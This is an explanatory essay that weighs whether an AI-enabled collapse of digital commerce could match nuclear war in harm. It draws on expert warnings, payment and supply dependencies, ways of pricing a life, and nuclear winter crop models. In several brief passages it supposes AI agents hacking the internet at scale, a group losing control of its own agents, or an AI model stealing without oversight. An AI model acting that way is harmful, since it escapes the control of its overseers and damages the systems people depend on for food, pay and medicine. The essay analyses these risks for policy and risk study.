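# Would an AI-driven collapse of digital commerce be as bad as nuclear war?

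## The claim and what it depends on

Digital commerce is all the buying, paying, ordering and shipping that needs working computers and networks, including much that happens outside online retail. A corner shop that takes cards and reorders milk through a wholesaler's website depends on it, as does the driver who delivers the milk. For years officials, investors and writers have warned that a cyberattack could do harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and the warnings have multiplied since AI systems became good at finding flaws in software. The strongest version of the claim is that AI-enabled attacks could bring down digital commerce across many countries for weeks or longer, and that this would be as bad as a nuclear war.

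The comparison seems odd at first, because a nuclear weapon destroys people and buildings, while a failure of digital commerce stops systems but leaves the people, shops, lorries and wheat intact. Any deaths would have to result from people being unable to get something they need.

The idea became less abstract in November 2026, when Microsoft had a daylong outage, American aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and bank outages delayed transactions, all within little more than a week. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reported that US officials had found no evidence of an attacker or of any link between the incidents.

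### Who has compared it with nuclear weapons

The closest public statement to the full claim came in February 2026 from Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary. He was one of seven former officials and security experts who answered the same question for Axios' newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), where he described an AI attack as "the equivalent of several nuclear bombs being used to totally paralyze another country". His main reason was that AI could strike the backup systems along with the original target, which would slow recovery. However, he compared the attack to several bombs used against one country, and paralysing a country is different from killing its people. According to the companion article, Axios' *The Big One* (2026), his main fear was that adversaries would turn off the lights.

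Panetta also warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while in office. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, counts that warning among the predictions of catastrophe that have so far failed to come true. It predates modern AI, so its failure doesn't refute a warning about modern AI, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the speaker's seniority.

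Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist, made the best-known written version of the claim in a 2019 essay for The Conversation. He feared "mass injury and death rivaling the death toll of a nuclear weapon", meaning a single weapon rather than a nuclear war. The deaths would come slowly, from lack of food, power or heating, or from crashes after someone tampered with traffic lights. Straub saw three ways this could happen: two countries could retaliate against each other in rising steps, a state or terrorist group could attack several power, water or industrial plants together, or someone could cause it by accident. Nearly all his examples involve physical infrastructure, such as the Saudi petrochemical plant where hackers tried to blow up equipment in 2017, and he hardly mentions shops or payments. He also argues that such an attack is more likely than a nuclear strike, because a missile can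 be traced to whoever launched it, while hackers can hide and so have less reason to fear retaliation.

Warren Buffett's 2017 remarks are often cited alongside this claim, but they support it less than their reputation suggests. He told his shareholders that cyber was "the No. 1 problem with mankind" just after saying that he didn't know much about it (C4ISRNET, 2017). When he went on to nuclear weapons, he compared the threats by how likely they were, not by how many people they would kill. He thought nuclear use was probably less likely than biological attack "and maybe cyber".

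The economics writer Noah Smith describes a worse outcome than anyone else. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion, he adds an AI shutdown of food production to his earlier list of ways the human race could die quickly, which nuclear war headed. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software. If AI stopped that software everywhere, Smith argues, people would begin to starve in a few weeks and civilisation would collapse soon after. This is not his top worry, because many firms build AI and people could probably use another system to repair the damage. His scenario also begins with farms and food factories shutting down, so it would be much more severe than a failure of payment and invoicing systems.

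Academic writers have made related arguments in more careful terms. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous AI cyber-weapons offer a "credible pathway to catastrophic risk", and they want societies to keep analogue ways of coping. A catastrophe could still be much less severe than nuclear war.

Many of the warnings that circulate alongside these ones make no nuclear comparison at all:

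- Robin Hanson, an economist, predicted in June 2026 a period of perhaps a few years with much less usable software. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* he reasons that AI will find security holes faster than firms can rewrite their code, so firms will withdraw products and strip out features.
- Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, advised people in October 2026 to keep a few weeks' spending in cash, along with food, water, backup power and a hand-cranked radio. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, connects the advice to an attack on the refrigerators of French supermarkets.
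- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. That is an enormous sum, and still under one per cent of what the world produces in a year.
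- The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, reached for the attacks of 11 September 2001, a global financial crisis and a pandemic, with a world war as the outer possibility.

These claims are separate from the claim that AI could start a nuclear war. Researchers have long speculated that AI could draw countries into firing missiles at each other. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes this scenario. The warheads would then cause the harm, including the damage to digital commerce.

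### The layers beneath a loaf of bread

A collapse of digital commerce would have to break the systems that supermarkets use to sell and restock goods such as bread. When a shopper buys a loaf, the till matches the barcode to a price and takes one loaf off the store's stock count. The shopper taps a card, and the terminal sends a request through a payment processor and a card network to the shopper's bank. An approval comes back in a second or two, although the banks settle the money between themselves later. That evening, ordering software compares the stock count with expected sales and sends an order to the warehouse, where another program prints the list of crates to load. Dispatch software assigns the load to a lorry, a driver and a route. The bakery then invoices the supermarket, which may pay weeks later, and the bakery uses the money to buy flour and pay wages.

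Those steps depend on shared infrastructure. Much of the software runs in cloud services, which are computers that a few large companies rent out. Telecoms networks carry the messages, and electricity powers everything, including the bakery's ovens.

Failures in different layers would affect shoppers at different speeds. If card payments fail, the checkout queue stops at once. If ordering fails, the shop runs low on bread over a day or two. If invoicing fails, shoppers may notice nothing for weeks, until a bakery runs short of money for flour.

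Most layers have a fallback, a slower way to do the same job when the digital system is down. Customers can pay cash. A manager can phone the warehouse and repeat last Tuesday's order, warehouse staff can work from paper, a driver may know the route by heart, and a mill that trusts a bakery can wait for payment. Some fallbacks work in practice. After a ransomware attack on the American payment processor BridgePay in February 2026, some merchants and local governments took cash (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*).

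These fallbacks may have limited capacity. Tronco cites a survey of 25 central banks in which more than 70% called a 24-hour outage at their country's largest payment provider a critical or significant threat to financial stability. In the same survey, 92% said offline digital payment was unavailable, or available only in limited or proprietary forms. In 2024, US Federal Reserve staff looked for a fully offline digital payment system in everyday use and found none. Some products sold as "offline" record the sale without a connection but need one later to move the money. So for now the fallback for cards is mostly cash, which people get from machines that need a network and electricity.

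A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on the system that has failed. Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University in Canada, gives a farming example in Økologisk Nu's *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026). A farmer without mains power can run irrigation from a diesel generator, but the pumps at fuel depots and filling stations are electric, so the generator stops when the farm's own tank runs out, within days or weeks.

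Pearce's example is a cascading failure, in which one system's failure causes the systems that depend on it to fail. Skinner gives another example from a 2018 US federal study of catastrophic power cuts, in which engineers could restore a hospital's electricity first and the hospital still could not function because the water and sewage systems that serve it were down. According to the study, people understood such dependencies poorly, including how long different services could run without power. Responders can also lengthen a cascade. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security policy, told Skinner that when recovery goes badly, responders take further systems offline as a precaution.

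In a common-cause failure, by contrast, many systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an attacker, even if none depends on another. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally took down machines running Microsoft's software at airlines, banks and hospitals that had no other connection. A common-cause failure can also start a cascade. Tronco notes that the update locked clients out of their payroll providers, which delayed some workers' pay.

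Cascades and common causes call for different protection. A supermarket can guard against a cascade by signing up a second payment processor, but that doesn't help if both processors run the same flawed program. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel was describing this kind of risk when he told Sabin that AI agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. If a collapse across many countries is possible at all, it would most likely start with a common cause, and cascades might then make it deeper and longer.

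### Three measures of a collapse, and three cases

The word "collapse" says very little until somebody states its breadth, its depth and its duration.

Breadth, meaning how many places fail at once, matters partly because help comes from places that still work. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that after a natural disaster in the United States, responders and supplies come from unaffected regions, but an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once and leave little help to send. One of the sharper objections to the claim is that an attack would not be this broad. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets or one industry, because an attacker would be foolish to use its best weapons on everything at once. This is a persuasive account of how a state would plan, but it applies less to accidents. Paul Nakasone,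 a former head of the US National Security Agency, worried in the same set of interviews about a group losing control of its own AI agents, and the CrowdStrike update caused widespread failures without an attacker.

Depth is how much of the work still stops once people are using their fallbacks. A failure is shallow if a country loses card payments but still has cash, ordering and deliveries. Duration determines whether stocks last, such as the bread on the shelf, the notes in people's wallets and the bakery's credit with the mill.

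"Nuclear war" covers just as wide a range, from a single detonation to an exchange of thousands of warheads, perhaps followed by nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop loss that soot from burning cities would cause. Straub's yardstick was one weapon and Panetta's was several, while a reader probably pictures the United States and Russia launching their full arsenals. A writer can make either disaster look worse by choosing which ends of the two ranges to compare. A year without digital commerce might well be worse than one small bomb in a thinly populated place, but a weekend of card payment problems would not be worse than even the smallest nuclear war.

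Three cases cover most of the ground between a nuisance and a catastrophe.

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments outage | One country, or the customers of one large provider | Cards and transfers fail; cash, ordering and deliveries continue | Days |
| Collapse of digital commerce | Many countries | Payment, ordering, dispatch and invoicing fail, with many of the cloud services and networks under them; electricity, fuel supply and industry continue | Months |
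| Infrastructure loss | A large region up to the whole world | Electricity, fuel supply and industry fail, and digital commerce with them | Months or longer |

The warnings fall into different rows. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) draws on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security. In the best case it reports, people would occasionally lose bank access or air travel for a day, which counts as a short payments outage. Pearce's warning of dry fuel pumps and Smith's of silent harvesters describe infrastructure loss, which also accounts for most of the deaths Straub had in mind. Hanson's prediction fits none of the rows well, since it is broad and long but fairly shallow. The middle row, which is the one at issue, has the fewest explicit descriptions.

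The second case could also lead to the third. A power cut stops digital commerce, but it is much less clear whether a collapse of digital commerce would cause power cuts. Power companies buy fuel and spare parts, and pay their staff, through the same systems as everybody else, so a long enough collapse might cut off electricity too. If it would, the second case is only an early stage of the third, and the comparison with nuclear war becomes far easier to defend.

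### How bad, how likely, how sure

Arguments comparing an AI-driven collapse of digital commerce with nuclear war tend to treat three questions as one: how bad a given event would be if it happened, how likely it is over a stated period, and how sure anyone can be of the first two answers.

Panetta spoke about severity and Buffett about likelihood, so treating their claims as the same makes them seem to agree when they were addressing different questions. Suppose a collapse would kill a hundredth as many people as a nuclear war but was a hundred times as likely. The expected deaths (probability multiplied by toll) would be equal, and a government might sensibly spend as much on preventing one as the other, even though the collapse would not be as bad.

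A probability is also of little use unless the event is specified. VandeHei and Allen quote the hedge fund Bridgewater, which in November 2026 was managing money on the assumption that an "economically destabilizing attack" had a one-in-three chance of happening within a year. An attack could destabilise an economy through share prices alone while every supermarket stayed open, so the figure can't be used as the probability of a months-long collapse. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", in one year or five, but "unprecedented" could describe any of the three cases.

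People in the wider debate about AI also use "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, to mean different things. Some mean human extinction, while others mean the fall of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but some may arise because they define doom differently.

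A forecaster's confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. Two forecasters can both say 10%, one after counting many similar events and the other on a hunch, and the second should revise the estimate much more when new evidence arrives. Digital commerce has never failed across many countries for months, so there are no similar events to count. Any estimate of the probability of such a failure depends on a chain of judgements about attackers, software, repair and fallbacks. After predicting years of trouble, Hanson asked himself how vulnerable electricity, cars, traffic lights and payment systems were, and answered, "I don't think we know."

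## How to weigh deaths, lost income and lasting damage

A collapse of digital commerce would at first stop systems without physically breaking anything, so the first losses would be undelivered goods, whereas in a nuclear war they would be lives. Anyone who calls the two equally bad has made a judgment about how much lost goods count against deaths, usually without stating it.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) describe a risk's severity by its scope (how many people it affects), intensity (how badly) and probability. Apart from how likely each disaster is, two disasters can be compared on at least five measures: deaths, years of life lost, lost income, recovery time, and the chance of never recovering.

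Counting deaths is the simplest measure, but it gives a newborn and a ninety-year-old the same weight. A million deaths among people with ten years left to live mean 10 million lost years of life, compared with 40 million if those people had forty years left. This could matter here, because a long shortage of medicines would probably kill the old and the sick first, while a warhead kills people of all ages nearby. Officials haven't settled how much age should count. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in February 2026.

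### Lost output, destroyed capital and dead workers

A bakery's output is a flow of loaves, and its ovens and building are capital, a stock that keeps the flow going for years. If the ordering system fails and the bakery shuts for a month, the town loses a month's bread, but the bakers can start again the day the system returns. Customers can also make up some losses later. A family that couldn't buy a washing machine in March can buy one in July, though a patient can't make up for missed insulin. If a bomb destroys the ovens, the town loses bread until someone builds new ones, using steel and labour that could have made something else. If the bomb kills the bakers, their deaths are a much greater loss than the bread, and the town loses their skills as well.

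Figures for a single year can hide this difference. Imagine two countries that each produce 100 units a year and own 300 units of capital. In one, an outage stops a fifth of production for six months, which costs 10 units. In the other, bombs destroy a fifth of the capital but kill nobody. If capital accounts for a third of output, a common textbook assumption, the bombed country's output falls by only about 7% at first, so its first year looks better. But it needs 60 units of new capital to get back to where it was, and the country with the outage needs none. (The 60 units can't simply go on top of the output that the lost machines would have produced, because a machine's price already reflects what it will produce.)

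Large losses of income and of life have sometimes happened separately. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) notes that many of the large falls in consumption that economists have studied come from three events: the two world wars and the Great Depression. Of these, the Depression is the closest to a loss of income alone, since the factories and workers were still there. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5% of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on economic output or on what the survivors consumed. Comparing the Depression and the flu only by output or only by deaths would therefore make one of them look minor.

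A long disruption can destroy assets it initially left intact. A farmer who can't buy feed slaughters the herd, and a bankrupt firm sells its machines for scrap. If the attackers also erase debt records, lenders and borrowers may take years to rebuild them.

Theft is different again, because it moves wealth without destroying it. If hackers take $1 billion from a bank, its owners or insurers are $1 billion poorer and the hackers are $1 billion richer, but the world has the same goods and equipment as before. The loss to the world is the effort spent on stealing and guarding against theft, the hardship of victims who needed the money more than the thieves did, and any trade that stops because people no longer trust their bank. That loss can be serious, but it is separate from the $1 billion stolen. Falls in share prices mostly reflect lower expected profits, so adding them to lost sales counts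 some of the damage twice.

### Thresholds that mix deaths and money

Several official and scholarly definitions of catastrophe use a number of deaths and a sum of money as thresholds, and an event qualifies by reaching either one. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death.

Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion. They deliberately leave the threshold between the two vague. Both pairs of figures equal $1 million per death.

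California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower bar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", from a single incident. Dividing the second threshold by the first gives $20 million per casualty. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly analysis summarises, had the same $1 billion but 100 people, or $10 million per casualty. The legislature doubled the implied value per casualty by halving the number of people, but it seems unlikely that anyone had concluded that lives were worth twice as much.

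The law's wording also fits a collapse of digital commerce awkwardly. Property includes intangible property, and theft is on the list of conduct that can make an incident catastrophic. A $1 billion theft by an AI model acting without meaningful human oversight could therefore qualify, even though the world would not be $1 billion poorer. But the definition doesn't mention lost income. A supermarket chain that couldn't sell anything for a month might lose more than $1 billion in sales without any clear damage to its property.

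OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, uses the broader term "economic damage", which would cover lost sales. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If these two vague quantities scale together, as with 2,000 people and $200 billion, the ratio is about $100 million per casualty. If they don't, it could be anything from about $22 million (9,000 people and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 people and $900 billion). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September the company was still using it to classify its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

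| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied price per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

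Each pair of numbers is a trigger for attention, and the two halves did not have to be equally bad. The pairs are almost certainly not serious attempts to price a life, so the hundredfold spread between them should not cause alarm. OpenAI itself uses two different pairs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, sets the threshold at 50 fatalities or $1 billion, as California does, and the company notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

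A threshold is also only a minimum. A flu pandemic that killed 10 million people and a nuclear war that killed 5 billion would both be global catastrophes under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, though the war would kill 500 times as many. A collapse of digital commerce could pass the same threshold and still be hundreds of times less severe than such a war.

### Converting $11.5 trillion into deaths

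If world output, about $115 trillion a year, fell by 20% for six months and then recovered completely, the loss would be $11.5 trillion (115 × 0.20 × 0.5). This is an illustration, not a forecast of what an attack on payment systems would cost.

The loss exceeds Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 figure of $10 trillion, but that sum would be roughly $15 trillion in today's money. Adjusted for inflation, the loss falls a little short of their figure, in the range they left vague. If lost output counts at all, the loss is more than ten thousand times California's figure.

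To turn the sum into deaths, economists would use the value of a statistical life, the amount that people or governments will spend, per death avoided, on small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they spend a total of $14.2 million and can expect to avoid one death. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Researchers estimate such values from real choices, for example by measuring how much more employers pay for dangerous work.

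An American estimate of the value of a statistical life is too high to use for the whole world, because people with less money can spend less on safety. According to Martin and Pindyck, estimates usually fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average of around 7. World output per person is about $14,000 a year, or $560,000 over forty years, and multiplying that by seven gives a world value of about $3.9 million per life.

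| Value per death avoided | Basis | Deaths equal in value to $11.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Bostrom and Cirkovic's ratio | 11.5 million |
| $3.9 million | Seven times average lifetime income worldwide | 2.9 million |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | 810,000 |
| $20 million | SB 53's ratio | 575,000 |
| $100 million | OpenAI's ratio | 115,000 |

The higher the dollar value placed on a life, the fewer deaths the economic loss is equivalent to. Even at the lowest value in the table, the $11.5 trillion loss is equivalent to 11.5 million deaths, roughly the scale of a terrible pandemic and far below the billions in the worst estimates of famine after a nuclear war. The loss would be equivalent to a billion deaths only if a life were worth $11,500, which is less than one year of world output per person.

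The total also leaves out how deep the loss goes. Output 5% below normal for two years costs $11.5 trillion, the same as a halt of all production for 36 days. People would call the 5% fall a bad recession, but the halt would include food, water and electricity, and could kill enormous numbers of people. A money total measures harm reasonably well when people give up things they can live without, but not when they run short of things they need to stay alive.

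Martin and Pindyck deal with part of this problem by comparing deaths with lost consumption directly. In their model each further cut hurts more than the one before, because people give up the least important things first. With a moderate setting for how fast the pain grows, and a statistical life worth seven times lifetime consumption, the matching cut in everybody's consumption is

matching cut = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7 × share of people killed)

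An event that kills 5% of people is therefore as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everyone's consumption, or a 21% cut if the harm from each further loss rises faster as people get poorer. The comparison uses a permanent cut because death is permanent.

The formula, run in reverse, makes a permanent 20% cut in everyone's income as bad as killing about 3.6% of the world's population, or nearly 300 million people, which is within the range of a nuclear war. But six months is one eightieth of forty years, and dividing by 80 as a rough adjustment gives about 3.7 million deaths, close to the result from the ordinary conversion. The length of the loss therefore changes the answer about as much as the full range of prices in the table does.

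Their model assumes that everyone starts with the same consumption and loses the same share of it, which wouldn't be true in a real collapse. If a quarter of the population lost 80% of their consumption and everybody else lost nothing, total consumption would still fall by a fifth, but under the same moderate setting the harm would be four times as great, equivalent to about 15 million deaths instead of about 3.7 million. The harm would be greater still if the loss were concentrated on people who were already poor.

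### Whether lost income causes deaths

These conversions compare how bad two harms are but don't predict that anyone will die. Researchers have separately studied whether losing income kills people, and their results are mixed.

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter followed Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank. Among men who had held their jobs for a long time, the death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. This is fairly good evidence that job loss caused the extra deaths, because mass layoffs are less likely than ordinary dismissals to single out sick workers. Comparing the death rates of rich and poor people gives much weaker evidence of cause, because illness also makes people poor.

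When incomes fall in poor countries, those who die are often babies. *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2011) used records of 1.7 million births in 59 countries and found that when national income per person fell by 1%, between 0.24 and 0.40 more infants died for every 1,000 born. The worked example cuts the year's output by 10%. If the relationship held for a loss that large, spread evenly across countries, roughly 300,000 to 500,000 more infants would die among the 120 million or so born each year in developing countries.

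Ruhm (2000), in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, found the opposite pattern in American states, where total deaths fell by about half a per cent when unemployment rose by one percentage point. Suicides rose, but deaths from road accidents and several other causes fell. The Pennsylvania result can also be true, because a recession can harm the people who lose their jobs while everybody else drives less and breathes cleaner air.

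None of this research covers a time when people had money but couldn't spend it. In an ordinary recession the shops are open, and a government can help by sending cheques. In a collapse of digital commerce, a nurse on full pay might be unable to buy food, and the cheques might not arrive. Income studies would then underestimate the deaths, perhaps badly. They could also overestimate them, because losing six months of income with a job to return to is less harmful than losing a career. Income studies are a reasonable guide to the economic after-effects of a collapse, but they are of little use for predicting what happens if food and medicine stop arriving.

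### Objections to pricing lives

The usual argument for pricing lives, which many people find offensive, is that governments can't avoid it. A ministry that spends $5 million on a safer junction but refuses to spend $500 million has already limited what it will pay. Without a price, lives can drop out of the calculation. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency was ending its practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, worried about how this would affect people's health. People who reject pricing lives can still compare the two events by listing deaths and dollars separately and asking which event is worse on each.

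A harder objection to answer is that the value of a statistical life is based on small risks, and Martin and Pindyck warn that people would pay far more to avoid certain death. The values also don't add up sensibly across a whole population. At seven times lifetime income each, everyone alive would together be worth 280 years of world output, which nobody could pay. This makes the method unsafe for pricing a nuclear war that might kill half of humanity. It is safer for converting lost output into deaths, as above, because even the highest result is about 0.14% of the world's population. If avoiding mass death is worth more than the method assumes, $11.5 trillion is equivalent to even fewer deaths, and the gap with nuclear war widens.

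The figures also rise with wealth, so using them person by person would count a banker's death as worse than a farmer's. Using one value for everyone in the world avoids this. But a lost dollar still hurts a poor family more than a rich one, so income losses need a correction like the fourfold one above.

Some philosophers reject the idea that many people's small losses can add up to outweigh one person's large loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man in great pain, trapped under equipment at a television station. Rescuers could free him at once by interrupting a World Cup match, and Scanlon thinks they should, however many millions are watching. By the same reasoning, no number of people going without new furniture could be as bad as a burned city. This argument is persuasive for small losses, and it would make the conversion in the table meaningless for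 most of the $11.5 trillion. But it doesn't apply to a family that loses its farm or a baby that dies, so a serious comparison would have to separate those losses from the small ones.

### Losses without recovery

The comparison so far has assumed that people recover. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered the case where they don't. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would think the opposite. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

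In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term for human extinction and for a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life, so a world stuck in poverty forever would count even if billions survived. A practical reason they give for treating such losses separately is that nobody can learn from the first one.

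On this view, a small chance that civilisation never recovers can outweigh everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that a large nuclear war had a 1-in-100 chance of permanently ending civilisation and a collapse of digital commerce had a 1-in-10,000 chance. Ord would then have reason to call the war close to a hundred times worse, even if both killed the same number of people at first.

People disagree about how much weight this deserves, as Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge, because it depends on how much the lives of possible future people count. Someone who thinks that only people already alive matter would treat extinction as about 8 billion deaths, and a war that killed 4 billion as half as bad. On that view, permanent losses are much worse than temporary ones but not incomparably worse, and the comparison depends mostly on the death toll.

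A collapse of digital commerce should be much easier to recover from than a nuclear war, because the fields, factories, libraries and skilled people would still be there. The loss would become permanent only if something else went wrong. Attacks might continue as fast as engineers could repair the damage, or the collapse might cut off the electricity supply or start a war. Social order could also break down even if buildings were intact. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that much of the damage from many destructive events comes from second-order effects on society, such as when frightened people stop cooperating. Nuclear war would have the same problem, with fewer survivors and less left standing to help them recover.

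## What simulations of nuclear war predict

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from a few hundred thousand to more than 5 billion. They depend mostly on how many weapons explode over cities and how much smoke from the burning cities stays in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so almost every estimate for a modern war comes from a model.

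### Deaths from the explosions

A nuclear explosion kills people with radiation, a blast wave that knocks down buildings, and heat that burns skin and starts fires kilometres away. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) cites an estimate by the British non-profit Article 36 that one 100-kiloton weapon could kill or injure about 300,000 people in a single city. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) The toll would vary widely with the city and the size of the bomb.

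The best-known figures for whole wars come from a 2022 study in Nature Food by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over cities and directly kill 27 million people. With 250 weapons, the direct deaths range from 52 million to 127 million, depending on the size of the bombs. Their largest scenario is a war between the United States and Russia that also hits China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Its 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons directly kill 360 million people.

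Those totals work out at about 270,000 deaths per weapon in the smallest war and 82,000 in the largest, although the weapons in the largest are nearly seven times as powerful. Presumably the attackers run out of big, crowded cities. Radioactive fallout would probably add only a small proportion to the deaths. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, estimates that explosions would kill about ten times as many people as fallout, according to the announcement of his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He thinks environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times more people than the explosions.

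### From warheads to famine

Most of the deaths in the highest estimates are from hunger, often in countries that no bomb hits. The calculation begins with soot, the fine black carbon in smoke:

soot reaching the upper air = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that escapes the rain

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the values researchers usually use to estimate soot from a nuclear war. They assume that each 15-kiloton bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain removes a fifth of the rising soot. They estimate how much material there is to burn from population density. With these values, a hundred such bombs put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.

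Rain clears smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but smoke in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in early 2020, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

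Xia and colleagues ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. Farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C in the mildest case and 14.8°C in the worst. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder on average in the last ice age. The cooling peaked within two years and lasted more than ten.

They then used the simulated weather to model harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. With the least soot, these crops produced 7% fewer calories over the first five years, which would still be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With the most soot, the loss reached about 90% in the third and fourth years.

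To estimate deaths from lost crops, the team had to assume how people would behave. In the version behind the best-known totals, countries stop trading food and people eat all the stored food in the first year. People also eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals. Each country then gives as many people as it can 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else, counted in the last column of the table, gets nothing.

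| War | Weapons | Direct deaths | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 5 | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 16 | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 27 | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 37 | 2.1 billion |
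| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| US–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 150 | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns that count people overlap, because the food model doesn't subtract the people the bombs killed. It also uses the 2010 population of the countries it covers, which was 6.7 billion.

### What drives the totals

The study's headline figure of more than 2 billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war comes only from the two scenarios with the most soot. Both look too large for today's arsenals. India and Pakistan together had about 350 warheads in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and neither has tested one as powerful as 100 kilotons. The scenarios with 15-kiloton bombs seem closer to what the two countries could do now, and in those scenarios between 255 million and 926 million people go without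 food.

The US–Russia scenario may be too large as well. The National Academies committee thought that countries at war would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them, and it proposed 2,000 warheads for future models of a large war. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, which falls between the table's last two rows. This estimate is rough because the first warheads might hit the cities with the most to burn, and many others might hit missile silos.

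Xia and colleagues calculated that if countries stopped trading food, with no war and no soot, their own harvests could feed only 94.8% of people. About 350 million would be left without food, more than in the smallest war, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. So closed borders probably account for much of the smallest war's toll. This result is also a reason to worry about a collapse of digital commerce, which could interrupt the grain trade too. However, the calculation assumes that trade stops completely and that countries have no stocks left.

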